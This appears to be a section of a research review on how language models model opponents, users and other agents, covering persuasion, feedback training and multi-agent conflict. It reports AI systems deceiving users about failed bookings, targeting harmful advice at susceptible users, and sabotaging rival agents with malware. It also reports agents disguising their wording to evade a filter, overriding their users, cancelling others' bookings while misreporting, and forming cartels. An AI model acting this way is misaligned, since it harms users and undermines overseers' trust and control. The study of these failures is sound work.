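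Once a model is told what its opponent believes, the rest of the task is easy. If a hider learns that the seeker expects it in the attic, it can choose the shed just by assuming that the seeker will look in the attic. The content of the belief did matter, since GPT-5.4 made worse choices when the researchers gave it a belief from a different game. But following such a simple rule isn't evidence of deep reasoning about the opponent.

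GPT-5.4's belief reports could still be useful even though they were less accurate than a constant guess. The opponents' true beliefs stayed close to 50%, so always saying 50% was typically off by about 11 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 was off by about 16. A report that is too confident can have a large error but still lean the right way, which is enough to choose the best action. With its own reports, GPT-5.4 chose the best action more often than the half expected by chance, although 54 decisions from six games are too few to support a firm conclusion.

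The study also tested Qwen3.6-35B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B in live play, but its findings about supplied and inferred beliefs come from GPT-5.4 and the small Qwen2.5 model. Those findings don't establish how later models would perform.

Written reasoning was a poor guide to how well a model predicted its opponent. One version of the small Qwen model, trained with rewards for accurate and consistent answers, almost always chose the action that followed from its own forecast, but its forecasts were less accurate than making the same guess every time.

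Mirakhor found a related gap between results and skill in a benchmark based on the game Among Us, where a hidden impostor tries to avoid being identified and voted out by the crew. In more than 8,700 games with 21 language models, players reported at fixed points whom they suspected. Ratings based on wins correlated strongly with how well models detected impostors (0.81) but only weakly with how well they deceived others as impostors (0.22). The crew's stated suspicions were well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave matched how often they were right. But these suspicions were beliefs about a hidden fact, whereas in hide-and-seek GPT-5.4 had to report what another player believed GPT-5.4 would do next.

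### What follows a move and what a move causes

To choose what to say, an assistant that negotiates for someone needs to predict how the other person would respond to each possible message. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, checked how often researchers test such predictions. They classified the main test in 106 works on modelling other agents, published between 1999 and 2026.

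| What the main test measures | Works |
|---|---|
| What another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
| Whether the system achieves its goal | 40 |
| What follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a real person responds to an action that the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

Only two of the nine works in the last row also compared a forecast with the person's response, and neither used a language model. In one, from 2014, an educational game picked its next teaching step at random, and the researchers predicted what the learner would do. In the other, from 2020, people watched a robot succeed or fail at a randomly chosen task, and the researchers predicted how much the people would trust it with other tasks. Jiang and Wang also read every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that met their conditions.

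The audit covers only the works collected for it. Both qualifying studies turned up only in a late search for such cases, so there may be others. The requirement for a real person is also strict, and it excludes Xie and colleagues' forecasts because they were about programs.

Recorded data can mislead because people choose their moves for reasons. Suppose that in 200 negotiations, half the counterparts are friendly and accept 80% of the time, while the other half are hostile and accept 20% of the time. Concessions change neither rate. But negotiators mostly offer them when the talks are going well, so the data would make concessions seem to increase acceptance.

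| Counterpart | Deals after a concession | Deals without a concession |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Hostile | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| All | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

A model that learned from the totals would correctly predict that a deal follows 68% of concessions and 32% of refusals to concede. If an assistant used that model to choose its moves, it would give things away for nothing. The difference is between two probabilities:

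P(response | history, move) and P(response | history, do(move))

The first describes what happens after people choose to make a move, and the second describes what would happen if the system made the move whatever the circumstances, which is what "do" stands for. They are equal if the history contains every factor that influenced both the move and the response. Here, a model that could distinguish friendly counterparts from hostile ones would predict that concessions make no difference. Cicero's imitation network failed to distinguish the two when it treated Russia's message of thanks as evidence of an agreement that England had never made.

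A model of a person may also leave out the agent's move. Jiang and Wang note that Carroll and colleagues tested their predictions of human cooks on new data, but that the predictions depended only on the state of the kitchen. The predictions therefore couldn't show how a person's reaction would depend on the agent's move.

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment to test a negotiation assistant. At a turn fixed in advance, the assistant can send one of two prepared messages, one that concedes an item and one that repeats the offer with a justification. Before the message is chosen, three predictors record how likely the person is to accept. One predictor is given only the conversation so far, another only the message, and the third both. A coin toss then decides which message the person receives.

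The score for each forecast is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the person accepts and 0 if not. The predictor given both the conversation and the message has to get a lower score than each of the others. If it beats the one given only the conversation, knowing the message improves the forecasts. If it also beats the one given only the message, its forecasts use information about the particular conversation as well as which message works better on average.

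Passing this test would not show that the assistant negotiates well, because the test covers only the next reply. In the educational game, a model that predicted learners' behaviour better led to a teaching policy that earned less reward.

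## Language models that model their users

The characters in belief tests are invented, but a chatbot usually talks with a real person. Language models learn by predicting text, and what people write depends on their age, education and opinions, so a model that infers these traits can predict better. Later training on human ratings adds another reason to infer them, because different people like different answers.

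Users often reveal their traits without stating them. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of users who mention a Kwanzaa celebration, write "no cap" or ask about playground games. A model may then tailor its recommendations to the group it associates with that cue, without telling the user.

### Reading and editing the user model

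In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a user model inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open chat model. They found no suitable conversations labelled with users' traits, so they had language models write 13,900 of them, each with an imaginary user of a given age group, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After the user's last message, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes to predict the trait from the model's internal activity at that point. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% of the time for gender and 96% to 98% for the other traits.

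To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited it while the model was answering:

new activity = old activity + N · v

Here v is the direction that a probe associates with a trait, and N sets the strength of the edit. For each trait, the researchers wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, editing the model towards opposite values of the trait, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the two kinds of user. GPT-4 matched between 93% and 100% of the pairs correctly, depending on the trait, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some edits changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. The model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after an edit towards low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available.

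Imaginary users may be easier to classify than real ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a related approach that adds an explicit or stereotyped cue about the user to a prompt. Probes trained on such prompts scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts in three small open models, but only about 0.4 on conversations without added cues. Part of this drop may come from a change in scoring, because the correct answer for conversations without cues was whatever the model chose in multiple-choice questions about the user. Chen and colleagues used whole conversations instead of single cues, so the result is a reason for caution about their probes but doesn't test them directly.

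Holmov and colleagues compressed each model's activity into 128 numbers. They trained this summary so that a copy of the model that received the numbers, but had not seen the conversation, would give the same answers about the user. Editing the summary changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer about a trait in 78% of attempts, compared with 21% for editing its activity directly. The edits to the summary also changed answers about other traits 37% of the time. The average summary, which represents a kind of default user, described a middle-income European man, though with low confidence.

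Newer models also respond to who the user is. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher. The effect varies by model and researcher. Models sometimes also represent whether they are being tested.

### Training a model to win approval

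A user model can become dangerous if training rewards a chatbot for pleasing its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from users simulated by language models. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations and the simulated users rated them. Training then made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

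At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour of some kind. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings if they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use or theft, and gave high ratings if it encouraged them to give in. Its advice was almost entirely sound at the start of training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them.

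Real users would not all reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of susceptible users. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. In a simplified example of what the training rewards, 2 of 100 users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98 approve only of sound advice.

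| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from 98 independent users | Approval from 2 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 98 | 2 | 100 |

The chatbot learned the last of these behaviours even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It gave those users harmful advice and behaved normally with the rest, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. The researchers had not told the chatbot to manipulate anyone, but its behaviour fits this report's definition of manipulation. The chatbot is the influencer, and the approval rating is its benefit.

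When Williams and colleagues had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot produced its answer.

### Why tests and remedies failed

The researchers found that the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. These tests contain few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A test with a representative sample of users would not help much either, because a chatbot that harmed every susceptible user would raise the overall rate of harmful answers by only two percentage points.

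One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter removed much of the obvious encouragement of harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was worse at catching.

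### From simulated users to deployed chatbots

The experiment shows that training a model on users' approval can teach it to identify and exploit a rare group of them, provided that they reward harmful answers and can be recognized from what they write. The researchers built both conditions into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people meet them or how clear the signs would be. In the therapy setting, the same model played both the chatbot and the users who rated it, so the chatbot may have learned to exploit quirks that people don't share. Williams and colleagues note that a test with real users would be expensive and could be unethical.

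Companies train chatbots on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe an experiment with Meta's chatbot, whose users can attach a heart to a reply. They trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more hearts than one trained without that reward, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

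That version also learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users might be emotionally dependent. But Han and colleagues compared topics, not types of user, so their results don't show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently.

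Real feedback is also much sparser than in the simulation. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a million replies produce about 1,000 hearts. If 2% of users were susceptible and reacted as often as everyone else, about 20 of those hearts would come from them. That may be too few to teach a chatbot to target susceptible users, although a large service sends far more than a million replies.

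A better-known failure came in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that this and other changes may have combined to cause the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, tests before release missed the flattery, and the company launched the update because users who tried it rated it well. OpenAI withdrew it after complaints. The update changed the model's manner in general, which made the problem easier to notice than harm to one user in fifty.

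*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot system in production, found that predictions of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct training reward, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers now use these predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

### How much does personalisation add to persuasion?

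*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were only slightly more persuasive when they knew more about the person they were talking to. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, most of them then discussed it with one of 19 models, and all of them rated it again. The average effect of a conversation depended on the model and its instructions, and was often around 10 points on a 100-point scale.

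The researchers tried three forms of personalisation. In the first, they gave the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on conversations labelled with such information and nine personal details. In the third, they used the same information to select replies. The table compares the combined result of the three with the effects of other changes.

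| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

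No form of personalisation added more than one point. To choose replies, the researchers trained another model to predict how much each candidate would change the person's opinion, then used the candidate with the largest predicted change out of at least 12. Cicero did something somewhat similar when it discarded draft messages based on their likely effect on the recipient. With commercial models, this selection method helped barely more than personalisation did.

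Dense factual argument explains much more of the persuasion. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, 62% of that model's claims were rated accurate, down from 78%. The errors were probably a by-product and not a cause of the persuasion, because telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

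These results measure only the benefit of extra information about a person, which is part of the benefit of a user model. Even without personalisation, the model could read the person's replies and adjust to them. The model that predicted persuasiveness also read the conversation so far, so it may have learned how different people respond.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites one in which GPT-4, given demographic details about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human debater in about two-thirds of trials, though that figure alone doesn't show how much the details contributed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested appeals for charitable donations, personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A persuader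 with an unreliable user model may therefore do better with a generic appeal.

### MindGames: asking before persuading

Ordinary debates make it hard to tell whether a persuader understands the other person or just has good arguments. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which success depends on what the target knows and wants.

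The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A out of three. The target at first prefers C because it doesn't know all the facts. In one example, the proposals concern AI policy, and the target wants safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if it also reveals that B improves both speed and trust, the target will choose B. The persuader is not allowed to lie, but to win it must steer the target away from the proposal the target would choose with all the facts, so a win is manipulation by this report's definition.

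The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" version, but has to ask in the "hidden" version. The target is a simple program that answers such questions truthfully, volunteers no other information and ignores rhetoric. A persuader that reveals facts at random succeeds at most 7.5% of the time.

People won 29% of hidden games, 11 percentage points more than OpenAI's o1-preview. In revealed games, the model won 78% and people won 22%. The model seldom asked everything it needed to know and gave away too much in its first message. It won 80% of 20 hidden games in a variant that made it choose explicitly on each turn between asking and revealing. This suggests that it could use information about the target but often failed to seek it. GPT-5.4 had a related weakness in hide-and-seek, where it chose well once it was told its opponent's belief.

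In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. They then replaced the program with human targets, who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own values.

| Target | People, hidden | People, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
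| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| Person with own values | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the target's values. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, though its lead was statistically reliable only in the revealed games. The 94% comes from 18 games. The researchers also excluded more than half of the games with people's own values, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match those values.

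In hidden games with role-playing targets, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts per game. The same conversations would have persuaded the program just 2% of the time. People were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered what they wanted. They could also accept the persuader's favourite when it looked as good as their own, whereas the program never switched in a tie. Some of these wins therefore left the target no worse off, and in 19% of games people chose a better option for themselves than the program would have.

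### Finding a susceptible person and tailoring an argument

The small effect of personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues found is consistent with the targeted manipulation in the feedback experiment. The chatbot therapist used its model of the user to decide whether to give good or harmful advice. A single trait was enough to decide this, and the choice changed the whole answer. In the political experiments, the language model had to persuade everyone of a position fixed in advance, so it could use personal information only to adjust its argument. Many of the same facts would have been persuasive without that information.

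A small average effect can also include a large effect on a few people. Personalisation would add 0.43 points on average if it moved everyone by 0.43 points, or if it moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and did not affect the rest. Nothing suggests that the second happened, but researchers would have to compare groups chosen in advance to rule it out.

The weakness MindGames exposed offers users little protection, because a model that rarely asks questions can still respond to what people tell it. Someone who confides in a chatbot may describe their loneliness or self-doubt without being asked.

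The evidence suggests that withholding personal data from a model would do little to limit political persuasion, which works mostly through large numbers of claims, so checking those claims matters more. For a chatbot trained on users' approval, developers could instead send the same request from pairs of imaginary users who differ in one trait and check whether the advice changes. When Williams and colleagues made such a comparison with their therapy chatbot, they found harmful advice that the standard tests had missed. The method only works if developers test the trait that the model has learned to exploit.

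## Language-model agents given conflicting tasks

A chatbot can exploit a susceptible user only if it correctly recognises that the user is susceptible, but agents can also do harm by misjudging each other. Anthropic tested this in the same August 2026 report that described the price-matching sellers.

### Three agents and one server

Each episode used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python program. One copy had to migrate it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. These instructions were incompatible, and no copy knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

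All the models quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents used their administrator rights on the shared machine to shut down rivals' programs, block rivals' accounts and disguise their own code. Some automated the sabotage with malware that copied itself.

The agents' belief that they were being sabotaged was wrong at first, because each rival was only following its own user's instructions. But an agent that acts on this belief gives its rivals real evidence of hostility. An agent that later finds its account blocked is right that a rival is working against it, but still wrong about the rival's reasons.

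Anthropic counted a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. With the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene.

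In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made a truce, so a high truce rate doesn't mean the runs were peaceful. Anthropic warns that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and may resort to force sooner.

### The bake-off

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict over languages with a bake-off, a contest to find which language made the program perform best. In the run that Anthropic describes, the agent assigned to Rust proposed the contest. In its written reasoning, it predicted that Rust would probably win, called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the program and gave up on their users' instructions.

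The agents cooperated, at least compared with endless sabotage, in that they agreed on a procedure, followed it and accepted the result. Ending up with one working program was also better than having three that kept destroying each other.

The choice of contest looks more like manipulation. Suppose a random draw would have given each language a one-in-three chance, and Rust was 90% likely to win a test of speed. By getting the others to accept the test, the Rust agent would have cut each rival's chance from 33% to 5%. It also took care to make the test look neutral. But its rivals were copies of the same model and probably knew just as well which language tends to be fastest. If they knowingly accepted poor odds to end a hopeless fight, the Rust agent did not manipulate them. Anthropic quotes the reasoning of the agent that proposed the contest but not that of its rivals, so there is stronger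 evidence that the agent attempted manipulation than that it succeeded.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a 2026 commentary, argues that the delegation failed despite the successful truce, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for. Some disappointment was unavoidable, since the three instructions could not all be carried out on one program. But the agents went wrong by choosing the winner themselves, using a standard no user had set, when they could have stopped and asked. The agreement also resembles collusion, because it came at the expense of people who had no part in it.

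### Whom to believe

Two other experiments in Anthropic's report tested whether agents can judge what others tell them. In one, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scouts, simple programs whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and the listener had no warning that any scout might be unreliable.

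The overlap lets the listener identify the liar. If two scouts disagree about a road's speed, either could be lying, but if a third also contradicts one of them, the listener knows which to ignore, provided only one scout lies. Anthropic compared the models with a rule of trusting every scout and a rule of ignoring a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% correct on the routing task, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

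The other experiment reversed the problem, because the group needed to listen to a single member. Four agents discussed a choice between two options and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while a fact that only one of them knew should have settled the matter. A choice between two houses might look like this:

| Fact | Known to | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| House A is larger | All four agents | House A |
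| House A is cheaper | All four agents | House A |
| House B is closer to the station | All four agents | House B |
| House A's foundations are failing | One agent | House B |

Across 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. Most groups did worse than random guessing because the discussion drew them towards the facts all their members already knew.

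A group can fail here because the informed agent never mentions its fact or because the others disregard it. The vote alone doesn't show which happened, and only the first failure is about knowing what others don't know. Agents can prevent even that failure without modeling each other if each one lists everything it knows before the discussion starts.

Anthropic points out that making agents generally more or less trusting would fix one of the two problems and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did well on both, so it can't just have been more trusting or more suspicious. But neither experiment combined the two problems. A harder test would use a group in which the only agent with a decisive fact sometimes lies, because the others could not catch its lies by comparing reports.

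### Did the weaker models fail to consider others?

Anthropic suspects that successful coordination depends partly on whether a model consistently considers what others think and foresees how they will react. It attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring inability to consider others' goals. It treats knowing when to stop and defer to a human as a separate question of judgement.

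The published reasoning only partly supports the first explanation. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. The plan required knowing what its rival wanted and how the rival's defences would respond. The agent apparently had a usable model of its rival but didn't use it to look for an agreement.

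Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a more basic mistake, in which some agents blamed a safety filter for what other agents were doing to them. The agents were solving mathematics problems when a fault put some of them in the same working directory. They killed each other's processes and launched decoys to protect their own. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down over certain keywords, so they began to disguise their vocabulary. Anthropic observed this only once, but in the same model that later made a truce in 98% of runs.

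None of this shows what the agents represented internally. In the conflict experiment, Anthropic recorded the agents' behaviour and written reasoning, but did not use probes or alter the models' internal activity. The system card reports that Mythos 5's internal state sometimes differs from its outward behaviour, so its written reasoning may leave things out. A truce also does not prove that the agents modelled each other accurately, just as agents did not need accurate predictions to play hide-and-seek well.

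### Other explanations

Security specialists in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* mostly blamed competing goals combined with too much access. That helps explain why the agents fought, but not why the models behaved differently, since Anthropic gave them all the same conflict.

Training could explain the differences. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, suggests that reinforcement learning can make agents overeager to finish their tasks, so that small mistakes in their instructions lead to conflict. An overeager agent might understand its rivals well and still attack them. Anderson also describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals after training meant to help it resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. By contrast,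 OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Something similar might explain why the losers of the bake-off gave in so easily.

The newer models may also have been better at making peace especially with copies of themselves. All three agents in a run were the same model, so a proposal that seemed reasonable to one was likely to seem reasonable to the others. This makes the 98% similar to a self-play score, and self-play scores greatly overstated how well Hanabi agents would do with strangers. But agents that are alike don't always make peace. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same report, agents that could talk to each other adopted the same strategy and all defected at once. A run with one agent from each of three companies would be the equivalent of cross-play.

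Mythos 5 may also have suspected that it was being tested. According to the system card, it is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that possibility. Anthropic's attempts to suppress this suspicion in other tests did not change the model's behaviour dramatically, so the suspicion probably isn't the whole explanation.

Anthropic could distinguish between some of these explanations by telling the agents at the start that the other agents have users who gave them different instructions. If the older models then stopped fighting, they had fought mainly because they misread their rivals. If they kept fighting, the cause was more likely what they were willing to do.

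### Agents that see the conflict and interfere anyway

Nobody appears to have repeated the shared-server experiment with other companies' models, and Anthropic released no code or full paper for it. The closest independent study is *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models from six families on 268 conflicts over resources such as disk space, network ports and meeting rooms. In each conflict, another task was already using the resource the agent needed. One agent that had to book a room for eight people cancelled another team's regular meeting to free the room, then reported only that the booking was done.

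In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the other task failed. When agents explicitly recognised the conflict, they deliberately interfered in 68.5% of runs, compared with 36.1% when they didn't recognise it. Some of this gap is expected, because it is hard to target another task without noticing it.

Xie and colleagues also added a sentence to the instructions, either asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work or permitting it to stop other processes. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with no added sentence.

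| Agent's behaviour | Asked to avoid affecting existing work | Permitted to stop other processes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the conflict | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Deliberately interferes | −6.9 | +7.7 |
| Refers the problem to the user | +4.9 | −3.5 |

Both sentences changed what agents did about a conflict but hardly affected whether they recognised it. This is evidence against ignorance of the conflict as the main explanation, at least in these cases. But an agent can recognise that a resource is in use without understanding another agent's goals. The other task was also usually an ordinary program that could not retaliate or negotiate.

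Newer models did not reliably interfere less either. Using the same software to provide tools and instructions, GLM-4.7 deliberately interfered in 50.2% of runs and the later GLM-5.3 in 60.5%. The choice of software may also affect how often a model interferes. When the researchers ran the same model on the same case in two such programs, its decision on whether to interfere differed 17.9% of the time. Most cases had only one run per setting, so part of that difference may be chance.

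### Coordination without guessing

Some later experiments suggest that agents often don't look for information about others even when it is available. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday tasks, such as ordering food for a group, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four of their settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. Claude models identified the unsupported claims, and the researchers did not check those labels against human judgements. When the researchers reran failed group orders, more succeeded if agents had to read their messages before ordering than if nothing was changed. These agents could have learned what others wanted by reading the messages, without having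 to infer it.

Agents can neglect each other even when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found that agents in teams checked for safety problems less often than agents working alone, and were more likely to treat a problem as someone else's responsibility. The gap between teams and single agents showed no clear trend with capability. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but making one agent responsible for safety did.

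Designers can also reduce how much agents need to predict about each other. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the team, each agent worked on a separate virtual machine, and all claimed tasks in a shared database. An agent could look up what the others were doing instead of inferring it from changes to its own files. Such a database would have shown the three agents on Anthropic's server that their instructions conflicted, but they would still have needed someone with the authority to choose a language.
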